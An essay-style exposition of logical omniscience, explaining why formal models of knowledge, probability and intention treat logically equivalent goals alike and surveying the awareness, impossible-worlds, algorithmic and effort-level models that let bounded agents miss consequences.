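# Logical omniscience and the goals of bounded agents

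## What logical omniscience is and why no real agent has it

Logical omniscience is the property of knowing every logical truth and every logical consequence of what one knows. Standard formal models of knowledge, probability and choice assume that agents have it, but no person or machine does. This matters for goals as much as for beliefs. A logically omniscient agent cannot tell two logically equivalent goals apart, but a bounded agent, which has limited time, memory or computing power, may pursue one wording of a goal and neglect an equivalent one.

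In a corridor of numbered doors, one agent's goal is to open door 89. Another's is to open the door whose number is the smallest prime factor of 8,633. Since 8,633 is 89 times 97, and both are prime, the two goals are achieved by opening the same door. A possible world is a complete and consistent way things could be. If mathematical truths hold in all possible worlds, then every world that meets one goal also meets the other. Statements that are true in exactly the same possible worlds are logically equivalent.

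The first agent can walk straight to its door. The second must do some arithmetic first, and if it tries dividing by the primes in order, the 24th division leaves no remainder. With a longer number, it may never reach a door. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares multiplying with factoring. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, whereas the fastest factoring method then known takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n. In September 2026 Eric Lu factored RSA-260, a 260-digit product of two large primes that had long been a public challenge. He used a known algorithm and about 4,900 days of graphics-chip time, at a cost of some $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. The products that now protect encrypted traffic have 617 digits,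 and Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that factoring one of those would take roughly ten billion times as much work. An agent whose goal is to open the door numbered with the smaller factor of such a product could check any proposed factor with a single division, but could not find the factor itself.

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. In November 2026 rumours spread that an AI laboratory had found a fast method, but the paper Anthropic released at the end of the month did not concern encryption that relies on factoring, as Tom's Hardware explained in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026). If someone did find a fast method, the doors could use one of the many harder problems instead.

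The philosopher Robert Stalnaker made much the same point with smaller numbers, in an example that Aaronson retells. Someone asked whether 43 × 37 is 1,591 can probably work it out, since (40 + 3)(40 − 3) is 1,600 − 9. The same person may well be stuck if asked for the prime factors of 1,591, although one fact answers both questions, so it is unclear whether they know the factors. Aaronson suggests that knowing an answer means knowing how to get it, and a person can have a fast method for multiplying without having one for factoring. Whether they have a fast method can also depend on what they notice. People generally find it hard to tell whether a large number is composite, but someone who sees that 432,150 ends in 0 can tell easily.

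### Where the assumption comes from

Closure is the property that an attitude held towards one statement extends to whatever follows from it, or to whatever is equivalent to it. Logical omniscience comes down to three closure conditions on knowledge:

- **Logical truths.** The agent knows every statement that is true in all possible worlds.
- **Entailment.** If the agent knows φ, and φ entails ψ, then the agent knows ψ.
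- **Equivalence.** If the agent knows φ, and φ and ψ are logically equivalent, then the agent knows ψ.

Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, lists seven conditions of this kind and notes that closure under entailment implies the rest. Equivalence is entailment in both directions, and a logical truth follows from anything, so an agent whose knowledge is closed under entailment would know every logical truth if it knew anything.

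Nobody wrote these conditions in on purpose. They fall out of the account of knowledge that the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka gave in 1962, which still dominates epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief. On this account, to learn something is to rule out possibilities. A person in a windowless room has to reckon with worlds in which it is raining and with worlds in which it is dry; when she steps outside and gets wet, she drops the dry ones. Write W′ for the set of worlds that an agent has not ruled out. Then:

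*The agent knows φ if and only if φ is true in every world in W′.*

Each condition follows directly. If φ is a logical truth, it is true in every possible world, including every world in W′, so the agent knows it. If φ entails ψ and the agent knows φ, then φ is true throughout W′, so ψ is too, and the agent knows ψ. If φ and ψ are true in exactly the same worlds, then φ is true throughout W′ if and only if ψ is, so the agent knows either both or neither. Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* sets out the same account for a formal language and adds a condition closely related to the second: an agent that knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, also knows ψ.

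So an agent that knows door 89 is unlocked thereby knows that the door numbered with the smallest prime factor of 8,633 is unlocked, and the same would hold if the number had 617 digits. This follows because the account represents a statement only as the set of worlds in which it is true. "2 + 2 = 4" and "Equilateral triangles are equiangular" are both true in every world, but they are about different things. Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019), in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, use this pair to argue that the content of a sentence includes its topic as well as its truth conditions. An attitude is hyperintensional if it can differ between logically equivalent statements, and everyday knowledge looks hyperintensional. It also seems not to include everything that follows from it. For example, Hawke and colleagues point out that someone can know that 113 guests came to a ball without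 knowing that the number of guests was prime.

Hintikka saw the difficulty and at first defended his rules by arguing that they describe what an agent cannot reasonably deny. On this view, if a man would accept an argument showing that q follows from what he knows, it is irrational for him to keep saying that he does not know whether q. Chisholm and Hocutt found this circular, and Jago agrees. Some agents would never accept the argument, if only because one of its sentences is too long for anyone to read. To cover these agents, the defence has to replace "an argument he would accept" with "a valid proof". It then assumes what it was meant to establish, that the rules hold whenever q follows.

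A more modest defence is that the model describes implicit knowledge, meaning everything that follows from what an agent knows, whether or not the agent has worked it out. That idealisation is harmless for some purposes in computer science, but not in security, where, as Halpern and Pucella observe, the adversaries of interest cannot factor large numbers. In a model where every eavesdropper can factor them, encryption that relies on that difficulty would not keep messages secret.

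By 1975 Hintikka saw the problem as four claims that cannot all be true: an agent knows something exactly when it is true in every world the agent has not ruled out; people miss consequences of what they know; a logical truth is true in every possible world; and every world an agent has not ruled out is logically possible. He gave up the last claim and allowed impossible worlds, which are descriptions of ways things could not be.

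### From knowledge to goals

Hintikka applied the possible-worlds picture to other attitudes besides knowledge. In a 1969 passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Logic*, he treats any attitude towards a statement as dividing the possible worlds into those in accordance with the attitude and those incompatible with it. Wanting is such an attitude. If a goal is only a division of the worlds into those that satisfy it and those that do not, then the two agents in the corridor have the same goal.

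Decision theory ends up in the same place. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent whose preferences satisfy a few axioms (it can compare any two options, its rankings do not run in circles, and so on) chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, an average of the values of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If the outcomes are possible worlds, the value of an action *a* is

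EU(*a*) = Σ P(*w* | *a*) · u(*w*),

where the sum runs over all worlds *w*, P(*w* | *a*) is the probability of *w* given the action, and u(*w*) is how much the agent values *w*. Now write down the two goals. Let u₁ be 1 in every world in which the agent opens door 89, and 0 in every other. Let u₂ be 1 in every world in which it opens the door numbered with the smallest prime factor of 8,633, and 0 in every other. In each world the two have the same value. But a function is nothing over and above its values, so u₁ and u₂ are one function, and two agents with that function and the same probabilities rank every action alike. A utility function takes a world as its input. It has no place to record the words in which somebody specified the goal.

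If we make the wording part of the world, so that opening door 89 *because the instruction mentioned 89* counts as a separate outcome, we change the goal. The agent now cares about the instruction as well as the door, and any two equivalent descriptions of this new goal still count as the same goal.

The assumption also enters through the probabilities. The probabilities of all the worlds add up to 1, and a logical truth holds in all of them, so it gets probability 1 however hard it is to prove. Leonard Savage, a founder of subjective probability theory, was unhappy about this. In a 1967 draft, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes at length, he imagined a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if that cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory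 could make allowance for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to believe that this would lead to paradox, but could not show it. Decades later, work on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, took up a closely related problem.

### Why computing power does not close the gap

Even with unlimited time, a computer fails the first closure condition in arithmetic. Arithmetical truth is undecidable, meaning that no computer program can correctly sort every statement about the whole numbers into true and false. This follows from the work of Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in the 1930s.

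Even if every statement anyone cares about had a short proof, finding those proofs could take too long. Gödel considered this possibility in a 1956 letter to von Neumann, which Aaronson discusses. A program can determine whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols by trying every string of that length, but for n = 1,000 there are some 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, and the stars would burn out long before it finished. Whether a much better method exists is, in modern terms, the question of whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution that fast, as with a jigsaw or a Sudoku. Nearly all specialists assume that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. In 2026, Anthropic published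 a proof of an algebraic counterpart, which it credited to one of its models, but by its own account the proof leaves P versus NP open, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* made clear.

The difficulty already arises in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", which is much simpler than arithmetic. A formula with n basic sentences is valid if it is true under all 2ⁿ ways of assigning true or false to them. With 100 basic sentences, that is about 10³⁰ cases. Deciding validity is coNP-complete. This means that a "no" answer can be checked quickly, given a counterexample, and that validity is at least as hard to decide as any other problem with this feature. A fast method for validity would therefore give a fast method for all of these problems and show that P equals NP.

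How hard a fact is to recognize also depends on how it is stated. Everyone can see that 1,001 pigeons do not fit into 1,000 holes with at most one to a hole. But Aaronson reports that when this fact is written as a propositional formula, the number of steps that large classes of algorithms need to prove it grows exponentially with the number of holes.

Probabilities are no easier to keep consistent. A set of probabilities is coherent if some assignment of weights to possible worlds, totalling 1, yields all of them. For statements of propositional logic, checking this is NP-complete. It is as hard as any problem in NP because assigning probability 1 to each of several formulas is coherent exactly if the formulas can all be true together, and deciding whether they can is the textbook NP-complete problem. It is in NP because a coherent set of n probabilities has a short proof of its coherence,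 a list of at most n + 1 worlds with their weights. So an agent that assigns probabilities to a few hundred statements may, in a bad case, have no practical way to find out whether they are coherent.

These results concern worst cases and rates of growth, and many particular questions are easy. But a problem of fixed size can also be impractical to solve. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard takes a fixed number of steps, so complexity theory alone does not count it as hard, but Aaronson puts the number at around 10⁶⁰.

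### What to ask of a bounded agent

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing the perfectly rational "economic man" with a conception of rationality fitted to the "computational capacities that are actually possessed by organisms". His term for this, bounded rationality, now covers many theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes theories that describe how limited agents decide from theories that recommend how they should decide, and it distinguishes both from the standard used to judge the result.

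A defender of omniscience could use that last distinction to argue that coherence is a standard for belief, just as the axioms of arithmetic are the standard for sums. Nobody rejects those axioms because children add wrongly. But Savage's bettor makes this argument hard to accept without qualification. A child who adds wrongly has made a mistake, whereas someone who declines to compute the billionth digit of π for a small prize seems to have made no mistake and ends up richer than if he had done the computation.

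The best-known argument for holding limited agents to the standard also involves money. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.6 to door 89 being locked and 0.5 to its not being locked. It then considers 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the door is locked, and 50 cents a fair price for one that pays a dollar if it is not. A bookmaker sells the agent both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one ticket pays, so the agent gets a dollar back and loses ten cents whether or not the door is locked. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own probabilities but together are certain to lose it money.

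The second ticket could be reworded to pay if the door numbered with the smallest prime factor of 8,633 is not locked. The bookmaker's profit would stay the same, but an agent that had not factored the number would see nothing wrong with its two prices. If the number had 617 digits, the agent would have no practical way of finding the fault, and neither would the bookmaker unless he had picked its two prime factors himself.

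The reworded ticket raises three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the agent sees that the two descriptions are equivalent, which depends on what it can compute and what it happens to notice. The second is whether an agent that sees the equivalence must give both descriptions the same probability and the same preference. Theorists call this requirement extensionality, and extra computing power does not show whether it is sound. The third is what the agent loses if it treats the descriptions differently, which depends on who is selling the tickets. An agent may be blameless in missing an equivalence and still lose money by it, or it may see the equivalence, treat the two descriptions differently, and never meet anyone who could profit from that.

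## Modelling an agent that misses consequences of its beliefs

Suppose an agent reads on a sign that door 89 is the target. Let p be the statement "door 89 is the target", and q the statement "the door numbered with the smallest prime factor of 8,633 is the target". On Hintikka's account, an agent that knows p also knows q, because p and q are logically equivalent. To describe an agent that knows p but not q, a modeller has to change either the worlds or the definition of knowing.

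Halpern and Pucella compare four ways to model an agent that misses consequences of its beliefs. None of them requires what an agent "knows" to be true, so they model belief just as well as knowledge.

### Four ways to let an agent miss something

The simplest is the syntactic approach, in which the modeller writes down what the agent knows. Each world w comes with a list of sentences, List(w), and:

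*The agent knows φ at w if and only if φ is on List(w).*

For the agent in the corridor, p is on the list and q is not. The worlds still determine what is true, but not what the agent knows. The modeller can list "p and q" without listing p or q on its own, or list p along with its negation. However, the modeller must know everything the agent knows before building the model, and so cannot learn much from it.

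An awareness model keeps W′, Hintikka's set of worlds that the agent has not ruled out, and adds a filter. Aware(w) is the set of sentences the agent is aware of at w, and:

*The agent knows φ at w if and only if φ is true in every world in W′ and φ is in Aware(w).*

Here p and q are both true throughout W′, but only p gets through the filter. This works well for an agent that lacks a concept. Economists usually assume that an agent is unaware of certain basic statements and of every sentence containing them, so someone who has never heard of prime numbers is unaware of any sentence that mentions them. But the agent in the corridor may understand q and have it written on a card in front of it. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, makes this objection with Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above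 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians do not know whether the conjecture is true, and the reason is surely not that they are unaware of it.

In the third model, algorithmic knowledge, the agent has a procedure, Alg, which takes a sentence and answers "yes", "no" or "don't know":

*The agent knows φ if and only if Alg(φ) = "yes".*

Suppose the agent's procedure looks up p in memory and tests q by dividing 8,633 by the ten smallest primes. It answers "yes" to p and "don't know" to q. With 24 divisions it would reach 89, which is a factor, and answer "yes" to both. The procedure is sound if it answers "yes" only when φ is true throughout W′ and "no" only when φ is false somewhere in W′, but the definition does not require soundness. Computer security researchers use this approach to model a standard kind of attacker, which can take messages apart and decrypt them with any keys it holds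 but cannot break the encryption. The attacker knows a message if its procedure can extract that message from what it has intercepted.

The drawback is that the modeller needs a particular procedure. Someone who wonders whether an eavesdropper has read her message may not know or care how the eavesdropper works. Halpern and Pucella recommend a list or an awareness set in that case.

The last model, which Hintikka turned to in 1975, keeps his definition that the agent knows φ if and only if φ is true in every world in W′. But W′ may now include impossible worlds, where the modeller chooses which sentences are true. Let W′ contain one ordinary world and one impossible world. Door 89 is the target in both, but in the impossible world the smallest prime factor of 8,633 is 83. Then p is true in both worlds and q only in the ordinary one, so the agent knows p but not q.

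Halpern and Pucella think the impossible-worlds approach comes closest to how things look to the agent. If Alice is unsure whether a number n is prime, she seems to have two possibilities in mind, although only one is a possible world. In an awareness model, a modeller who knew that n was prime could give Alice a single world, in which n is prime and she is not aware of it. Nothing in that model would correspond to her thinking that n might be composite.

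Deciding which impossible worlds to include is harder. Someone who understands multiplication would notice something wrong with a world where the smallest prime factor of 8,633 is 83, if they looked at it closely. Halpern and Pucella answer that people don't look closely, but describe worlds loosely and discard the ones that fail some quick test. An agent that cares whether each of k numbers is prime would start with 2ᵏ worlds, one for each way of labelling the numbers prime or composite, and only one of these is possible. A quick test might discard the worlds in which 3 is composite but keep both those in which 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1 is prime and those in which it is composite. With more computation, the agent can run a better test and discard more worlds.

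### When the four models are equivalent

In one sense it makes no difference which model we choose. Take any finite set F of sentences, however odd. Each of the four models can represent an agent that knows exactly the sentences in F, and can do so alongside any consistent set of facts about the world. Halpern and Pucella credit this result to earlier work, and the proof is short:

- In the syntactic model, let the list be F.
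- In the algorithmic model, let the procedure answer "yes" to the sentences in F and to nothing else.
- In the impossible-worlds model, let W′ contain a single impossible world, at which exactly the sentences in F are true.
- In the awareness model, let the agent be aware of exactly the sentences in F, and let W′ be empty. Every sentence is then trivially true "in every world in W′", so the filter does all the work.

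The construction for awareness is artificial because it describes an agent that considers no world possible. If the agent must consider at least one possible world, everything it knows must be true there, so the sentences it knows must be consistent. An awareness model then cannot represent an agent that knows both p and its negation, but an impossible-worlds model still can, provided that all the worlds in W′ are impossible.

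This matters once we add probabilities, because a probability distribution needs at least one world. We naturally define the probability of φ as the total weight of the worlds in W′ where φ is true. In an awareness model these are ordinary worlds, and p and q are true in the same ones, so they have the same probability. The filter affects what the agent knows but not the weights. Halpern and Pucella point out that this is fine if the probabilities are objective facts, but not if they are meant as the agent's own estimates.

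With impossible worlds the estimates can differ. Give the ordinary world in the corridor example weight 0.7 and the impossible one weight 0.3. Then p has probability 1 and q has probability 0.7, which is a sensible description of an agent that is sure of its door and fairly confident about the arithmetic. The weights of the worlds still add up to 1, but the probabilities of a sentence and its negation may not. If neither q nor its negation is true at the impossible world, their probabilities add up to 0.7. If both were true there, they would add up to 1.3. Halpern and Pucella show that, in general, a single sentence's probability only has to lie between 0 and 1.

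This comparison omits the other two models because they use lists and procedures, not worlds, to determine what the agent knows, so putting weights on the worlds would change nothing. I think the result favours impossible worlds quite strongly for an agent that chooses by expected utility.

 The awareness model would force that agent to bet on both descriptions of its door at the same odds.

### Missing hard consequences but not easy ones

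The main objection to these models is that they can fit any agent. Since F can be any set of sentences, no general law of knowledge holds in all of them. Halpern and Pucella prove that the only valid principles left are those of propositional logic, with "the agent knows φ" treated as a sentence with no inner structure. Saying that the agent misses q because q is not on its list, or because it has not ruled out a world where q is false, only restates the failure, since the same kind of model would also fit an agent that knew q and missed p.

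Real agents miss consequences more systematically. Solaki (2017), in *Steps out of Logical Omniscience*, observes that even the brightest mathematician can know the axioms of set theory without knowing all their consequences, and that players who can see the state of a game often miss a winning strategy that follows from it. But people do not miss every consequence, so Hawke and colleagues set an upper and a lower bound on what an agent knows. Agents do not know everything that follows from what they know, but someone who knows that Jones is horrendously late must also know that Jones is late. Hintikka's model violates the upper bound, and an unrestricted list violates the lower one. Hawke and colleagues think that restricting which lists are allowed is either ad hoc or requires giving up the idea that the contents of knowledge are as fine-grained as sentences.

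An obvious fix would be to say that an agent knows whatever follows *easily* from what it knows. Unfortunately this brings omniscience back, because easy steps add up to hard ones. Consider these descriptions of a door:

1. the door numbered 89
2. the door numbered with the smaller of 89 and 97
3. the door numbered with the smallest prime factor of 89 × 97
4. the door numbered with the smallest prime factor of 8,633

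Anyone who knows a little arithmetic can get from each description to the next. If an agent knew everything that followed by an easy step from what it already knew, its knowledge would extend from the first description to the last, and through longer chains to any theorem that has a proof. Parikh uses an argument of this form against the idea that we could sort sentences into "fine grains", where anyone who believes one sentence in a grain believes the others. Belonging to the same grain would have to be transitive, but a series of easy steps can lead to a sentence that is hard to reach directly from the first. Which steps are easy also varies from person to person, while the grains would have to be the same for everybody.

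One way to model an agent that misses consequences of its beliefs is to count the effort it needs to confirm a sentence. In 1984 the computer scientist Hector Levesque separated implicit belief from the explicit beliefs an agent actually has. In *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* (2015), Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque replace the single category of explicit belief with a series of levels, B₀, B₁, B₂, …. A sentence is in level k if an agent asked about it could confirm it with at most k units of effort.

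The agent's information consists of separate items, and each item is a set of partial descriptions of the world, at least one of which is right. The item "p or r", for example, consists of one description in which p is true and nothing else is settled, and another in which r is true and nothing else is settled. Because a description can leave sentences open, even "s or not s" is not automatically true in it, and so logical truths do not come free. A sentence is in level 0 if some item makes it true in all of that item's descriptions. The agent also strikes out any description that conflicts with a settled fact, and it can put conjunctions together from their parts. Higher levels come from reasoning by cases:

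*A sentence is in level k if there is some basic sentence s such that it would be in level k − 1 if the agent assumed s, and also if the agent assumed not-s.*

Suppose an agent learns that door 89 is unlocked if the light is on, and that it is unlocked if the light is off. Neither item alone settles whether the door is unlocked, so "door 89 is unlocked" is not in level 0. But the first item settles it if the agent assumes that the light is on, and the second settles it if the agent assumes that the light is off, so the sentence is in level 1.

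Klassen and colleagues show that every level contains the levels below it and only contains what follows from the agent's information. If that information is finite, every consequence appears at some level, and case-splitting never needs to go deeper than the number of relevant basic sentences the agent has not settled. For any fixed k, a program can check whether a sentence is in level k in polynomial time, as long as each item of information is given as a list of alternatives. Converting a complicated sentence into that form can take exponential time, but an agent with many simple facts would rarely face this problem.

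This avoids the problem of the chain, because the effort accumulates. It also meets both of Hawke and colleagues' bounds, at least in simple cases. For example, an agent with "p and r" in level k also has p in level k. The logic has no numbers, but a modeller could express the arithmetic in binary digits. Guessing the digits of a factor one at a time is then a nested series of cases. The factor 89 has seven binary digits, while the prime factors of a 617-digit product of the kind used in encryption have about a thousand each.

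The depth of case-splitting may not measure what agents find hard. Suppose an agent learns "the target is door 89 or door 97" and "if the target is door 89 or door 97, the agent is in the right corridor". Anyone would conclude at once that the agent is in the right corridor. Yet this conclusion is not in level 0, because neither item alone makes it true and neither contains a settled fact that would let the agent strike anything out. The agent has to split into cases to reach it, as in the example with the light. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to compare their levels with human performance. They also note that an agent with contradictory information can derive anything at a high enough level, and they leave it to the agent to decide how much effort a question deserves. In Solaki's related approach, an agent reaches a conclusion by single steps of reasoning, each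 of which uses up some of its resources.

Hawke and colleagues ask what an agent must also know if it knows something, regardless of what it can compute. Their answer depends on what sentences are about. On their account, the content of φ includes the content of ψ if ψ is true in every world where φ is true and the topic of ψ is part of the topic of φ. An agent who knows a content knows all its parts. Jones's being late is part of his being horrendously late, so even an agent who reasons poorly cannot know that he was horrendously late without knowing that he was late. By contrast, q concerns prime factors and p does not, so an agent can know p without knowing q.

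A consequence that introduces a new topic is not always hard to see, though. "The door numbered with the smallest prime factor of 15" introduces the same new topic as q does, but almost everyone would see that it is door 3. A consequence can also be hard to see without introducing a new topic. The clues and rules of a Sudoku, taken together, are already about which digit goes in which cell, and so is the solution. If somebody knew the clues and rules as a single content, the solution would be part of it, and they would know the solution without working it out. Hawke and colleagues can reply that people hold such information in separate fragments, which is another part of their theory. But then fragmentation explains the difficulty, and we need an account of when the fragments combine.

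Their third ingredient is that reasoning can destroy knowledge. Beth knows Theorem 1 because her reliable tutor told her. She also believes Theorem 2, on the word of a professor who is usually right but is mistaken here. When she works out that the two theorems are inconsistent, she sensibly stops believing Theorem 1. Theorem 1 and the inconsistency, which is a mathematical truth, together implied that Theorem 2 was false, but by reasoning correctly Beth lost her knowledge of Theorem 1. This counts against the view that people implicitly know the consequences of what they know.

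### What counts as knowing

Stalnaker saw a problem with the idealisation. Klassen and colleagues quote him as writing that computation is "unintelligible as an activity of a deductively omniscient agent". He still defended keeping it, arguing over several decades that the alternatives rest on a worse account of belief. On his view, to believe something is roughly to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. We attribute beliefs to explain what agents do, and for that we need to know which possibilities they are acting on, not which sentences are in their heads.

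A store of sentences would also misplace the boundary of an agent's beliefs, because storing a sentence is neither necessary nor sufficient for having the information available for use. A person may be unable to recall a stored sentence when it matters, and nobody needs to have stored "4,012 is greater than 7" to answer correctly.

Stalnaker proposed that an agent that knows p but hesitates over q is ignorant about words. It believes the one proposition that both sentences express, but does not realise that the second sentence expresses it. This is plausible for someone who does not know what "prime" means, but less so for the agent in the corridor, which may know what every word in q means and how to read the numeral. Those facts, together with the rules of arithmetic, determine which door q picks out, so a logically omniscient agent that knew them would also know which door it was. Stalnaker's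 further answer was to divide the mind into parts that do not share all their information.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has recently restated the difficulty for theories of probability. The standard theory treats everything an agent believes as instantly accessible. A more realistic theory would drop this assumption, preferably without supposing that agents store information as sentences. Schwarz does not think it is obvious that this can be done, because what an agent can access may depend on lower-level facts about its workings that follow no simple pattern.

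Parikh objects that logicians began with a logic that implies omniscience and then adjusted it, without first saying how anyone would measure what an agent knows. He measures knowledge by the agent's choices, as Frank Ramsey did in the 1920s when he derived a person's probabilities from the bets they would accept. In *Logical Omniscience in the Many Agent Case* (2007), Parikh applies the same idea to several agents and defines what they know by the strategies they follow in games.

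Parikh distinguishes two kinds of belief for a single agent. The first needs no language. A dog digging for a bone has a plan, and in this sense it believes φ if φ is true in every world where the plan would work. Within any one plan, these beliefs are closed under logical consequence, so, as Parikh remarks, creatures without language have no trouble with logical omniscience. The second kind belongs to agents whose plans contain sentences. If an agent reaches a step of the form "if φ, do α; otherwise do β" and does α, then it believes φ. It need not have stored φ in advance, since at that step it may look φ up, try to derive it, or go and check, within its limits.

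In the corridor, an agent whose plan is to walk to door 89 and open it believes both p and q in the first sense, since its plan works only in worlds where both are true. Suppose its plan is instead to check at each door whether the number is the smallest prime factor of 8,633, open the door if it is, and walk on otherwise. If the agent runs out of time for the arithmetic at door 89 and walks on by default, it does not believe, in the second sense, that this is the right door. The same agent might open the door if the condition in its plan were "if this is door 89". So on Parikh's account, the wording of a goal matters when the agent's plan includes it as a condition to test.

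This gives a clear meaning to missing a consequence, and an observer who knows what the agent wants can check for it. It does not predict which tests an agent will pass, which Parikh regards as a merit. A chess champion may see twenty moves ahead in an endgame but not in the middle of a game, and most people cannot do it at all. How much an agent works out depends on its habits, expertise and mood, and he thinks any formal theory that made this look easy would almost certainly be wrong. Klassen and colleagues work on the assumption that a rough measure of effort is better than none, which seems reasonable for a machine whose designers wrote its reasoning procedure.

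## Why an intention need not extend to an equivalent description

A patient goes to the dentist to have a tooth filled. She knows it will hurt, but she does not intend to be in pain. Unlike the agents in the last section, she has worked out the consequence of her action, and a better reasoner in her place would not intend the pain either.

The side-effect problem is how to model an agent that intends something without intending the side effects it expects. Suppose we apply Hintikka's picture to intention, so that an agent intends whatever is true in every world that accords with its intentions, and suppose these worlds are all among those the agent believes possible. If a patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that fillings always hurt, she is in pain in every world where she gets what she intends. It follows that she intends the pain.

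One can defend this sort of result for knowledge as an idealisation, or by saying that the agent knows the consequence implicitly. *A Representationalist Theory of Intention* (Konolige and Pollack, 1993) rejects that defence for intentions. An ideally rational patient would foresee the pain with certainty but still not aim at it.

### Three early logics for artificial agents

The problem became pressing for AI researchers who wanted to specify machines that form plans and stick to them. Many started from the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions are partial plans to which an agent has committed itself. Lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) list the requirements that the field came to place on a theory of intention. For example, agents should believe that their intentions are possible and should not believe that they will fail to carry them out. The last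 requirement, which the slides also call the "package deal" problem, is that agents need not intend all the side effects they expect.

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque published the best-known of these logics in 1990. Each world in their logic is a complete history, and the agent chooses among the worlds it believes possible. Its goals are whatever is true in all the chosen worlds. Goals are therefore closed under both logical and believed consequence, so the patient has pain as a goal. Rao and Georgeff point out in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) that everything the agent believes inevitable also becomes a goal, including that the earth is round.

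Intentions are more selective than goals, because Cohen and Levesque build them from persistent goals. An agent keeps a persistent goal until it believes either that it has achieved the goal or that it never can. Suppose the patient later hears of an anaesthetic. She gives up the goal of being in pain but keeps the goal of having the filling, although she knows she has not yet been in pain and still could be. So being in pain was never a persistent goal, and she did not intend it.

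Rao and Georgeff object that this only works if she changes her mind. If she keeps believing that fillings hurt, she never drops the pain as a goal, so under this logic she intends it. That seems wrong, since whether she intends the pain today should not depend on what she learns next week. The objection is stronger for logical equivalence. Agents in this logic are logically omniscient, so they never stop believing that two equivalent statements are equivalent, and whoever intends one intends the other.

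Rao and Georgeff's logic gives the agent separate sets of worlds for its beliefs, its goals and its intentions. Each world is a tree whose branches are the courses of action open to the agent. Every belief world must have a corresponding goal world, which is the same tree with some branches cut away, and every goal world must have an intention world related to it in the same way. But there may also be goal and intention worlds that match no belief world. In one of these, the patient has her tooth filled and feels nothing. Since at least one of her intention worlds contains no pain, she does not intend the pain, however firmly and permanently she believes that it will come. She can still use the belief in planning, for instance by packing a strong painkiller.

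This solution has a drawback. In a companion paper from the same year, *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, Rao and Georgeff accept that their logic captures only a weak form of Bratman's thesis that it is irrational to intend what one believes one will not do, but not irrational to intend something without believing one will do it.

It also leaves much of the closure in place. An agent that intends φ, and intends that φ implies ψ, intends ψ. It also intends every logical truth. These two rules close its intentions under logical consequence, and so under logical equivalence. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that their agents are logically omniscient, and mention a weaker semantics that would partly help. But that semantics still attaches an intention to a set of worlds, so it could not distinguish two equivalent descriptions.

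Konolige and Pollack gave up this style of logic and represented the agent's state of mind directly. In their model each intention is a separate set of worlds, and the agent intends φ only if it has adopted exactly the set of worlds where φ is true. The set of worlds where the patient is in pain differs from the set where she has a filling, so she can adopt one without the other. Intentions are therefore no longer closed under entailment. They are still closed under equivalence, because equivalent statements are true in the same worlds.

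All three logics allow the patient, at least sometimes, not to intend the pain, but none of them allows an agent to intend to open door 89 without intending to open the door numbered with the smallest prime factor of 8,633.

### Knowing an equivalence and intending one side of it

Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, argue that closure under equivalence has to go as well. They list four closure principles, and count a logic as suffering from the side-effect problem if even one of them holds in it:

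1. If φ entails ψ by the rules of the logic, then an agent that intends φ intends ψ.
2. If φ implies ψ necessarily, or the agent knows that it does, then an agent that intends φ intends ψ.
3. If φ and ψ are equivalent by the rules of the logic, then the agent intends both or neither.
4. If φ and ψ are necessarily equivalent, or the agent knows that they are equivalent, then the agent intends both or neither.

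The two descriptions of the door fall under the fourth principle because they are equivalent by arithmetic but not by the logic of "and", "or" and "not" alone.

Such principles can fail because of ignorance or lack of control. Someone who has never heard of cysteine, or does not know that it comes from animals, may intend to keep to a vegan diet without intending to avoid cysteine. Khaitovich and Özgün take the control constraint from the philosophers Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein, who hold that agents can intend only what they believe they have control over. Ignorance also affects belief, but the control constraint is specific to intention and similar attitudes, and it applies even to agents that know every relevant fact.

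Khaitovich and Özgün give two examples in which the agent knows that two descriptions are equivalent. In the first, a man will certainly lose his teeth unless he has a treatment that halves the risk. By agreeing to it, he intends to save his teeth with a 50% chance, but not to lose them with a 50% chance. In the second, a citizen pays her taxes to stay out of trouble. The monarch always spends tax money on official ceremonies, so her taxes are paid if and only if they are paid and spent on ceremonies. She knows this, but she intends only to pay her taxes, not to fund ceremonies.

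The tax example convincingly shows that an agent need not intend both sides of an equivalence that it knows to hold by custom. But the equivalence in the example is not logical. The monarch could have spent the money on roads, so there are possible worlds in which the citizen pays and no ceremony benefits.

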